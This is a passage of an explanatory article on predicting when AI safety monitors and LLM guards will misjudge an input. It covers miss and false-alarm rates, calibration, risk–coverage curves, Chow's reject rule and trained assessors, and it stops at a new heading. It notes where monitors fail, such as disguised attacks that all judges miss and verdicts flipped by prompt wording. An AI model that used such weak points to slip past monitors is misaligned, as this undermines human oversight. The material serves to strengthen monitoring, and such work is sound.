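# Can a safety monitor's reliability on a given input be predicted before running it

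## What is being predicted, and what the forecaster may look at

A safety monitor is a program that reads what passes through an AI system, such as a user's request, a model's reply, or an action that a software agent is about to take, and judges whether it is harmful. On a public chat service, for example, a filter reads each user's message before the service passes it to the chatbot or blocks it. Some monitors are ordinary classifiers, some are probes (small classifiers trained on a neural network's internal activations), and many are now large language models with a written policy in the prompt. All of them make mistakes, and the question is whether anyone can predict, before running a given monitor, which inputs it will get wrong.

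A forecaster is any rule or model that takes an input and, before the monitor runs, returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the monitor's verdict on that input will be right. It doesn't have to determine whether the input is harmful. For example, a chat filter may often misjudge messages like a nurse's question about a fatal dose of insulin, and a forecaster can learn this without knowing what the nurse intends.

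Monitors go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful item that the monitor passes as safe; a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define a rate for each, with separate denominators:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{harmful items passed}}{\text{all harmful items}}\qquad\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

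One study ran 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples of model behaviour, half of it misbehaviour and half benign. Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and the models that missed little tended to flag too much. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found an extreme form of the same trade-off in content filtering, using two small open models. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful content but flagged 85% of harmless content, including a sentence in which someone recalls coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless content but missed 54% of harmful content, including a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children.

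### The average and the single input

A monitor's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right on some test set, so it depends on the test set as much as on the monitor. If the inputs fall into situations $s$, then

$$P(\text{right})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{right}\mid s).$$

*CUBICS* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to estimate how well safety-relevant machine-learning components perform. Engineers argue for a guarantee in each situation, then combine the guarantees according to how often they expect each situation to occur. Suppose a chat filter is right on 99% of small talk and 70% of coded slang. If slang makes up 5% of traffic and small talk the rest, the filter's accuracy is about 97.6%. If slang rises to half of traffic, the same filter's accuracy falls to 84.5%.

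The mix can move for reasons that look like good news. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a neural network at the wheel and a separate monitor that brakes when a crash is near. More training for the driving network sometimes made the monitor less effective, because the hazards that remained were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle. Some training made the network's own driving safer and the car as a whole less safe. (They use "coverage" for the share of would-be crashes that the monitor prevents. The word has a different meaning below.)

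Two monitors with the same accuracy can also differ in how predictable their mistakes are. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. System A always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night. System B does better overall, but its failures are random. The paper argues that A is safer because a human can take over after dark. This holds only if someone acts on the forecast and does take over; otherwise B is safer because it does better overall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

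A forecaster tries to estimate $p(x)$, the chance that the monitor gives the right verdict on input $x$. If the monitor always returns the same verdict on the same input, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and any forecast in between reflects the forecaster's ignorance. But language models usually sample their answers, so $p(x)$ can also lie between 0 and 1. If a monitor reaches the right verdict on seven runs out of ten, the best possible forecast is 0.7, however closely the forecaster studies the input.

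Setting the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into each word) to zero reduces flips in verdicts between runs but does not eliminate them. In the tests in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Those models were judging the quality of answers. The direct evidence on safety comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), which gave five language models records of AI agents' behaviour and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. When each identical prompt was run three times at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the model.

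This wavering is concentrated on certain inputs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran quality judges ten times and found that the main one flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where it ever wavered. The wavering also doesn't show up much in averages. When Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as a judge of paired answers, the overall score moved by about one point while 21.2% of individual outcomes changed. The 21.2% figure should not be applied to safety monitors, because Yorke's judge could also call a tie, and many of the changes were into or out of ties.

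The disagreement rate gives a rough sense of how much this randomness limits a forecaster. If runs are independent and each is wrong on a given input with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so a disagreement rate of 6.8% means that $p(1-p)$ averages 3.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that this monitor is wrong 15% of the time. The chance of being wrong twice on the same input is then $15\%-3.4\%=11.6\%$, so roughly three quarters of its mistakes would recur on a second run, and a forecaster might be able to predict those.

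### Four levels of information

How good a forecast can be depends on what information the forecaster may see. This information can be divided into four levels, ordered roughly from earliest to latest to arrive.

| What the forecaster sees | For a chat filter | Pre-run? |
|---|---|---|
| The input alone | The message: its wording, language, topic, likeness to messages the filter got wrong before | Yes |
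| Activations of a model that has read the input | The chatbot's internal state after reading the message and before replying | Yes, if that model is not the monitor |
| A cheaper monitor's internals or score | A small classifier's score of 0.55 on a message meant for a larger monitor | Yes, for the larger monitor |
| The monitor's own finished verdict | "Harmful", with a confidence of 0.97 | No |

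A pre-run forecast is made before the monitor has processed the input, while a post-run forecast uses the monitor's verdict or confidence score. A forecaster that reads the monitor's own activations after it has taken in the message, but before it has written anything, falls between the two. This is not strictly pre-run, but it still avoids the computation needed for the monitor to write out its reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a slightly different distinction. Their benchmark allows forecasters that use a model's activations on the input and excludes those that use its outputs, partly because a forecaster that never sees the output is harder for the model to manipulate.

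Activations and a lightweight monitor's score are computed from the input, so they contain no information about it that the input doesn't. They are useful because they give the forecaster the results of computation it may not be able to do itself. For example, a forecaster that only counts words can't find the meaning of a long encoded message, but a model that has read the message may have decoded it. When the monitor samples, its finished verdict also shows how that particular run turned out, which the input alone does not determine.

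The older literature on classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to Chow's 1970 work on rejection, makes a related distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the component that decides whether to decline a rejector. A "separated" rejector runs before the classifier and uses only the input. It works with any classifier and saves computation when it rejects an input, but according to the survey it is typically used only to catch novelty, or inputs unlike the training data. A "dependent" rejector uses the classifier's output, so it can also catch ambiguity, where the input is familiar but the classifier is still unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to a way for pre-run forecasts to do more than detect novelty, which is to train a separate model, an assessor, on a record of where a system has succeeded and failed.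 The assessor still runs first, but it has learned something about the system's own weaknesses. How much it learns in practice has to be measured.

Forecasting a monitor's reliability before it runs, without its informative verdict, is useful mainly because running the monitor takes money and time. Weng and colleagues chose small models for their main tests, reasoning that throughput and latency make the largest ones impractical as routine judges, and Yang and colleagues mainly used models priced below $10 per million output tokens. With a good pre-run forecast, an operator can skip a monitor that is likely to fail and go straight to a stronger one or to a person (deferral), or can choose from several monitors the one most likely to be right on this input. If the forecaster costs a tenth as much as the monitor, it saves money only when it avoids more than a tenth of the monitor's runs, before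 counting the cost of whatever replaces them. A post-run forecast is often enough when the only aim is to choose cases for human review and delay does not matter.

### How to score a forecaster

Let $v_i$ be 1 if the monitor's verdict on input $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_i$ be the forecast. Of the $n$ inputs, $n_1$ have right verdicts and $n_0$ have wrong ones.

AUROC measures ranking. Take one input that the monitor gets right and one that it gets wrong, both at random; AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gives the higher number to the input with the right verdict. Counting ties as half,

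$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,v_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,v_j=0}\left(\mathbf 1[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a_j]\right).$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so a forecaster can halve all its numbers and keep its AUROC.

Calibration is about the numbers themselves. Of all the inputs that receive a forecast of 0.8, the monitor should be right on about 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast $\bar a_b$ and the actual share of right verdicts $\bar v_b$ in each bin, weighted by the number of inputs $n_b$:

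$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar v_b-\bar a_b\right|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts, and rewards both ranking and calibration:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i-v_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better, but no forecaster can expect to score zero on a monitor that samples. Even one that knew every $p(x)$ exactly would score the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.034 for the least repeatable judge that Weng and colleagues tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a forecaster that always states the monitor's overall accuracy $q$ scores $q(1-q)$. This baseline is small for an accurate monitor, so a low Brier score means little unless it is compared with the baseline.

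Coverage and selective risk describe what happens when somebody acts on the forecasts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier with a selection function that accepts or abstains on each input. With a forecaster, the selection function can simply accept every input whose forecast reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i (1-v_i)\,\mathbf 1[a_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i\ge\tau]}$$

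Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error that goes uncaught because the system accepted the input. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots one against the other.

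### A thousand messages

Suppose a chat filter reads 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. It misses 10 of those and raises 38 false alarms, which makes 48 errors, or an error rate of 4.8%. (A filter that passed everything would make 50 errors.) A forecaster sets aside the 100 messages on which it predicts the filter is least reliable, and these contain 24 of the 48 errors. All 24 are false alarms.

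| | All messages | Set aside | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Misses | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| Right verdicts | 952 | 76 | 876 |
| Error rate | 4.8% | 24% | 2.7% |

This forecaster is useful by the usual measures, but the filter still lets through the same 10 harmful messages as before. The tenth of messages set aside contains 24 errors, compared with about five in a random tenth, and selective risk at 90% coverage is 2.7%. However, if the 76 correct verdicts set aside include, say, 10 harmful messages that the filter had caught, the miss rate among the accepted messages rises from 20% to 25%.

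The other measures don't reveal this either. If the forecaster states 0.76 for the messages it sets aside and 0.973 for the rest, its calibration error is essentially zero, because those are the true shares of right verdicts in each group. Its Brier score is 0.042, against 0.046 for always stating 0.952, and its AUROC is 0.71. But if only the misses count as errors and the false alarms are left out, its AUROC is 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It gives the filter a 97.3% chance of being right on each of the ten messages that matter most.

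Even a well-built forecaster can have this problem. Misses are a fifth of the errors here, so training or selecting a forecaster on overall error mostly rewards it for predicting false alarms. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) similarly argues that a classifier's error rate on a rare class can stay high because that class adds so little to total error. Real monitors' confidence scores show a similar pattern. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but also the highest miss rate. Its calibration error was 0.063 on harmless items alone and 0.310 on harmful items.

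So forecasts have to be scored separately for misses, using an AUROC in which only misses count as errors and the share of misses set aside at each level of coverage. This requires many harmful examples. If a forecaster set aside three of the ten misses above, a 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Hu, and Yang and colleagues, both used test sets that are about half harmful, which eases the shortage. But error rates and selective risk measured on such a set don't describe live traffic, where harmful messages may be one in twenty or far fewer, so they need reweighting before they are used to set a threshold.

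## Confidence scores once the monitor has run

Most monitors return a confidence score with each verdict, which takes no extra computation. A language model that answers "harmful" or "safe" first assigns a probability to each word, and the larger of the two can serve as its confidence. An operator who can wait for the monitor to finish can use this score to forecast whether the verdict is right. Because the score draws on everything the monitor computed, it is a natural standard for forecasts made before the run. A pre-run forecaster does well if it ranks inputs by risk of error nearly as accurately as the score does, since its forecast arrives earlier and can let the operator skip the run. But a pre-run forecaster trained on the monitor's past failures could beat the score if the score is poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

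### When a verdict should go to a person

The basic rule for acting on a confidence score comes from Chow, who derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and sending the input to a person costs $c$. Let $h$ be the chance that the input is harmful, given everything the monitor has computed. Passing the input then costs $h$ on average, flagging it costs $1-h$, and review costs $c$. The cheapest action is to

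$$\text{pass if } h<c,\qquad \text{review if } c\le h\le 1-c,\qquad \text{flag if } h>1-c.$$

This rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss on every input, so no other rule with the same information can have a lower average loss. If the loss from a review is more than half the loss from an error, review is never the best action, because the likelier verdict has at most a one-half chance of being wrong.

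The rule works without exact probabilities, as long as each score is on the correct side of each threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c=0.2$, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

For safety monitors, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss has loss $m$, a false alarm has loss 1, and a review has loss $c$. Passing an input with probability $h$ of harm then has expected loss $mh$, so the operator should pass it only when $h<c/m$. With $m=10$ and $c=0.2$, the operator should pass inputs with less than a 2% chance of harm, flag those above 80%, and review the rest.

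Chow's paper also shows that the error rate follows from the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. Let $R(t)$ be the share that goes to review when the operator reviews every verdict whose chance of being wrong exceeds $t$. Raising $t$ slightly releases a few verdicts from review, each wrong with a chance of about $t$. Adding up these slices gives the accepted errors as a share of all inputs:

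$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s).$$

An operator with exact probabilities could therefore work out the error rate without labelling any verdicts. If a thousand accepted verdicts had an average confidence of 97%, about 30 of them would be wrong. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. Operators have to use the monitor's scores instead. Those scores can be too high or too low, or they can rank the verdicts in the wrong order, and these faults need different remedies.

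### The area under the risk–coverage curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, sums up the whole curve in one number. Sort $n$ verdicts from most to least confident, and let $w_j$ be 1 if the $j$th verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\right).$$

The inner average is the selective risk after accepting the $k$ most confident verdicts, and the outer one averages that risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. With four verdicts, one of them wrong, AURC is 0.06 if the wrong one has the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it has the highest, though the error rate is 25% either way. The most confident error raises AURC more because it counts in every inner average.

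AURC depends on the error rate as well as the ranking, so it can mislead when monitors differ in accuracy. If the overall error rate is $e$, ranking inputs at random gives an AURC of about $e$, and ranking every error last gives about $e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. It is useful to report how far a confidence score moves AURC from the random value towards the perfect one.

At a single level of coverage, what matters is how many of the verdicts set aside were really wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, derive a formula for this. When abstention leaves the remaining answers unchanged, it reduces to

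$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{e-(1-k)\,g}{k},$$

where $k$ is the coverage and $g$ is the share of errors among the verdicts set aside. The chat filter in the earlier example had an error rate of 4.8%, and 24% of the verdicts set aside at 90% coverage were wrong. The formula gives $(4.8\%-2.4\%)/0.9$, or 2.7%, as before.

### How well monitors' own scores do

The most direct measurements of safety monitors' scores come from Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, which puts seven existing test sets into one format. The sets cover harmful replies, harmless requests that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgements, disguised attacks, general safety violations, offensive dialogue and veiled hostility towards groups. Each contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models chose either option A (flag) or option B (do not flag) for every item. A model's confidence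 was the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

All six were overconfident, with calibration errors ranging from 0.126 to 0.368. In the table, "rescaled" means after temperature scaling, a simple correction explained in the next part. The values in the last column come from applying the formulas for random and perfect orders to Hu's figures.

| Model | Calibration error | Rescaled | Error rate, all verdicts | Most confident 80% | Most confident half | AURC | Share of possible gain |
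|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 49% |

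(Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision and with one random seed.)

Setting aside the less confident half of the verdicts lowered every model's error rate by 7 to 14 percentage points compared with setting aside a random half. The gain was broadly similar when Hu ranked items within each test set, so it doesn't come mainly from dropping whole test sets on which a model does badly. But the scores recover only 29% to 70% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring, which leaves a good deal of room for another forecaster. These error rates count misses and false alarms together, so they don't show how many misses went to review.

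Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The low error on harmful items, which matter most, mainly reflects that the model flags nearly everything with high confidence, which is right for almost all harmful items and wrong for most harmless ones. Separate calibration errors for the two groups are also hard to interpret. If a perfectly calibrated monitor flags 100 items with 80% confidence and 80 of them are harmful, its confidence is 0.2 too low on the harmful items, where every flag is right, and 0.8 too high on the harmless ones, where every flag is wrong. The split shows which way a monitor errs, but a large gap in one group doesn't prove that its probabilities are bad.

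The choice of score matters too. Hu also asked the six models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at ranking errors. Agreement among five sampled answers was also worse than the token probabilities at ranking errors for every model, and it was better than the self-ratings only for OLMo, and only slightly.

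Four guards, models trained specifically for moderation, were somewhat better calibrated than the general models. On six of the seven test sets (Hu left out the moral judgements, which guards aren't designed for), their calibration errors ran from 0.076 to 0.178, against an average of 0.205 for the general models. Their AURCs ran from 0.069 for WildGuard to 0.174 for ShieldGemma, against an average of 0.140. The training data for WildGuard and another guard, Aegis, overlaps with two of the test sets. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and changing the threshold on its confidence can't make up for the types the policy leaves out.

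A monitor's score can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with safety. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error switched between misses and false alarms in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set. OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of immoral actions and flagging 3% of acceptable ones to missing 2% and flagging 73%. A forecaster fitted to the scores from one prompt would need refitting for the other.

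Most of these models are small and old by late 2026 standards. The six general ones have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 to early 2025. Hu added a few reference models, and the results don't suggest that progress alone fixes the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini made errors on 15.3% of items and had an AURC of 0.093, which is about 43% of the possible gain. The newer GPT-5.4-mini doesn't expose its token probabilities, so an operator who relies on it has to use self-ratings or repeated runs.

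More recent guards are still overconfident. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard in *Safety Reconstructed*. They attribute the problem to training a guard to predict a single verdict word, which rewards it for relying on telltale phrases. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request reversed some guards' verdicts. Their own guard hides parts of the text, reconstructs them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and compares how well each label explains the text. Its calibration error was better, at 0.088, but calibration error doesn't measure how well the guard's score ranks its errors.

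### Why temperature scaling leaves the queue unchanged

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence. A monitor's two probabilities can be written as a single number $z$, the logarithm of the odds of harm. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning it back into a probability:

$$h_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards one half. Hu fitted one $T$ per model on half the items and tested it on the rest. The best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

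The AURCs did not change. Dividing $z$ by a positive constant changes neither its sign nor which of two verdicts has the larger $|z|$, so the verdicts and their order by confidence stay the same. For example, two "safe" verdicts with $z=-6$ and $z=-3$ have confidences of 99.8% and 95.3%. With $T=6$ these become 73% and 62%, which may be much closer to the monitor's actual accuracy, but a reviewer who starts with the least confident verdict still reaches the second one first, and a confident error stays just as far down the queue. Rescaling can still change how many verdicts fall below a fixed threshold such as 80%.

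With more than two possible answers, the order can shift slightly, but the benefit is tiny. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of image classifiers, one network's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.908 to 0.909, even when they fitted the temperature on the test set. When they fitted it on separate data, AUROC fell to 0.892. Some calibration methods that change the training did much more harm. Label smoothing, which trains a network to avoid extreme probabilities, lowered AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814 on a similar network. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to such methods lowering confidence on every example, including the easy ones, which erases much of the difference between easy and hard.

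Treating "safe" and "harmful" verdicts differently can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B was right on about 91% of the items it passed but only about 77% of those it flagged, a difference that a single threshold ignores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes, stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. Its evidence comes from satellite and aerial imagery, but the argument also applies to a monitor whose "safe" and "harmful" verdicts have different error rates.

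### Good calibration, poor abstention

Good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good abstention. A monitor that is right 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing what to review. A monitor that reports 99% on every right verdict and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet an operator could remove every error by abstaining whenever it reports 98%.

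In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the same split in trained models. They used different rewards to train versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state a confidence. Rewarding accuracy and calibration gave a calibration error of 0.05 and an AURC of 0.51. Rewarding the model for ranking right answers above wrong ones gave a much worse calibration error, 0.24, but a better AURC, 0.44. A third version, rewarded only for accuracy, had almost the same average confidence when it was wrong (0.98) as when it was right (1.00).

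They then tested the models on medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy among accepted answers. The version trained only for accuracy couldn't reach the target at any threshold, and temperature scaling made no difference. The version trained for ranking reached 78.9%, but only by declining 97% of the questions. The version trained for calibration met the target on the questions used to set its threshold but reached only 72.2% on new ones. Conformal methods aim to guarantee that a threshold will meet its target on new questions. None of these tasks involved safety verdicts, but the distinction between calibration and ranking doesn't depend on the task.

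An operator needs ranking to decide which verdicts to review first. They also need calibration to decide where to stop, because Chow's thresholds are probabilities that the operator compares with costs.

Entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's probabilities are, can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For a single two-way verdict, it ranks items exactly as confidence does, so it adds nothing. A more elaborate version samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures the spread across groups. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on four small models answering general and medical questions. With Qwen3-4B, one of these models, many questions had an entropy near zero because every sample agreed, and these included both right and wrong answers. No threshold can separate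 answers that have the same score. A probe trained to predict the model's errors gave those questions different scores, and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. Combining the probe with entropy improved decisions about when to abstain in most tests. The main exception was the hardest set of medical questions.

A confidence score can also become less useful when developers improve the model. Zhang and colleagues trained three language models to answer factual questions more accurately and found that the training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, even as error rates fell. A probe refitted to the trained model could still largely pick out errors. If monitors behave the same way, developers who make a monitor more accurate should expect to refit the method they use to predict its remaining mistakes.

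### When every judge agrees on the wrong answer

Another way to estimate reliability after the run is to use several monitors and count their votes. The more they disagree, the less reliable the majority verdict is. This fails when the monitors share a weakness. If all five monitors miss a disguised attack, the vote is unanimous, so confidence is at its highest even though the verdict is wrong.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied the problem in panels of 5 to 17 language models. The panels' tasks included choosing the better of two answers, spotting fabricated facts and checking multiple-choice answers. Majority votes were wrong on between 19% and 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. To forecast which ones, Ba and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how each judge tends to respond, without using any correct answers. It produces a risk score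 from three signals:

- how evenly the panel's predicted preference is split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' responses would predict
- how much the judgements move when the two answers swap places or the instructions change

Averaged over five benchmarks, the risk score separated wrong votes from right ones with an AUROC of 0.702. The best simple alternative, the entropy of the panel's average probability, scored 0.673. The error rate was 14.7% among the half of the votes with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% among the half with the lowest entropy.

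The improvement is modest overall, but the method also works where agreement among the judges is uninformative. Ba and colleagues compared items on which exactly the same judges had voted the same way, so any score based on the votes alone could do no better than chance, at 0.5. Their risk score reached 0.693, and the judges' average confidence reached 0.621. In one case a panel voted unanimously for the wrong answer, and the warning came from the third signal, the judgements' unusual sensitivity to the order of the answers.

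This kind of check requires many judgements. In the two smallest benchmarks, five judges evaluated each item under six conditions, so each forecast took 30 judgements. Those benchmarks also contained few errors to learn from, and on one of them the score was close to guessing (0.539) when the panel's average confidence was high. The study didn't test safety monitors. Its finding that a panel can behave differently when its unanimous verdict is wrong is encouraging for monitors, but an operator would need to check whether disguised attacks produce the same differences.

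### A good enough post-run forecaster is a better monitor

Once a monitor has labeled an input "safe" or "harmful", predicting whether that verdict is wrong also predicts the correct answer. If the verdict is "safe" and has a 70% chance of being wrong, the input has a 70% chance of being harmful. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should flip any verdict that is more likely to be wrong than right. If the operator keeps every verdict a forecaster labels right and flips every verdict it labels wrong, the final verdict is correct exactly when the forecaster's label is correct, so the new monitor is exactly as accurate as the forecaster.

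In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) wanted to estimate how often a guard errs on private traffic that nobody may read. They gave a separate model the input and the guard's verdict, and asked it whether the verdict was right. They tested this model on 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, each time without having shown it any examples from that dataset.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Miss rate | Best forecaster's accuracy |
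|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 49% | 83% |

The forecasters in the last column were versions of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any of the guards, with ten worked examples in the prompt. Reversing every verdict that the best forecaster predicted was wrong would raise Granite Guardian's accuracy from 58% to 84%. But an operator who can run GPT-5.4 on every input could also ask it directly whether the input is harmful. The gain probably comes from having a better model reread the text, not from predicting the guard's particular errors. Forecasters that saw less of the text did worse. One that received only a noisy numerical fingerprint of it changed accuracy by between −0.5 and 3 percentage points. On Qwen3Guard, even the best forecaster improved on the guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

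A monitor's own confidence can't prompt a flip when errors cost the same, because the verdict is by definition the option with the higher probability. Unequal costs change this. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, passing an input costs $10h$ and flagging it costs $1-h$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$10h>1-h,\qquad\text{that is, when } h>\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 9.1\%.$$

The operator should flip a "safe" verdict once the chance of harm passes 1/11, even though the verdict is still probably right. Among 1,000 "safe" verdicts with a 12% chance of harm, passing them all lets through 120 harmful inputs, which is as bad as 1,200 false alarms, while flagging them all causes only 880 false alarms. A "harmful" verdict should stand unless its chance of being wrong exceeds 10/11. If human review costs less than 10/11 as much as a false alarm, it is better than either passing or flagging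 inputs near the threshold.

Here temperature scaling does affect what happens to an input. An overconfident monitor might put the chance of harm at 1%, well below the 1/11 threshold. With $T=6$, close to the value Hu fitted for Gemma-2-9B, the same score becomes 32%, and the operator should flag the input. The right decision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Gemma-2-9B flagged about 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones. At those rates, if one message in twenty were harmful, only about 15% of the messages it flagged would be. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should overrule all of those flags and let every message through. If a miss is ten times as bad, the flags should stand, because 15% is above 1/11.

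Before the run, none of this is possible. A forecast that the monitor will probably be wrong doesn't say whether it will miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Suppose that a filter's record on questions about medicine doses looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 24 | 36 |
| Filter passes | 8 | 32 |

The filter is wrong on 44 of these 100 questions, so a well-calibrated pre-run forecaster gives it a 56% chance of being right on the next one. That number doesn't measure how likely the person asking is to mean harm. In the full record, the chance of harm is 40% after a flag and 20% after a pass. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and a review is a fifth as bad as one, human review is the best choice whenever the chance of harm is between 2% and 80%. Both figures fall in that range, so the question should go to a person whether or not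 the filter flags it, and running the filter would be a waste.

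## Forecasts from the input alone

Anyone who recognises a question about medicine doses can predict the filter's reliability on it, without running the filter, by looking up how often it was right on earlier questions of that kind. An assessor extends this to inputs that don't fit a ready-made category.

### Building an assessor

For the chat filter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect messages that the filter's developers did not use to train it, and label each one harmful or harmless.
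2. Run the filter on every message, and record a 1 if its verdict is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second model, the assessor, to predict the 1 or 0 from the message alone.
4. Give the assessor a new message. Its output is the forecast, and the filter doesn't have to run.

The assessor can be very simple. One common kind starts by turning the message into a list of numbers $f(x)$. These may be word counts or an embedding, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Logistic regression then gives each number a weight and converts the total into a probability:

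$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot f(x))}}.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[v_i\ln a(x_i)+(1-v_i)\ln\big(1-a(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $v_i$ is the recorded 1 or 0. If the filter often errs on messages that contain a certain slang word, that word gets a negative weight and lowers the forecast.

The messages have to be new to the filter because classifiers usually do better on examples they trained on, so the record would overstate the filter's accuracy. The assessor needs new test items for the same reason. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had records from many systems on the same items, so they put all the records for each item in either the training set or the test set. This prevented an assessor from being tested on an item whose difficulty it had already learned.

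The main drawback is the amount of labelling required. In traffic like the thousand messages described earlier, 10,000 labelled messages would contain 480 errors but only 100 misses, a small sample for learning what misses have in common. The record also covers only one system, although sharing an assessor across several systems can reduce the number of items each system has to process.

### Failure rates by category

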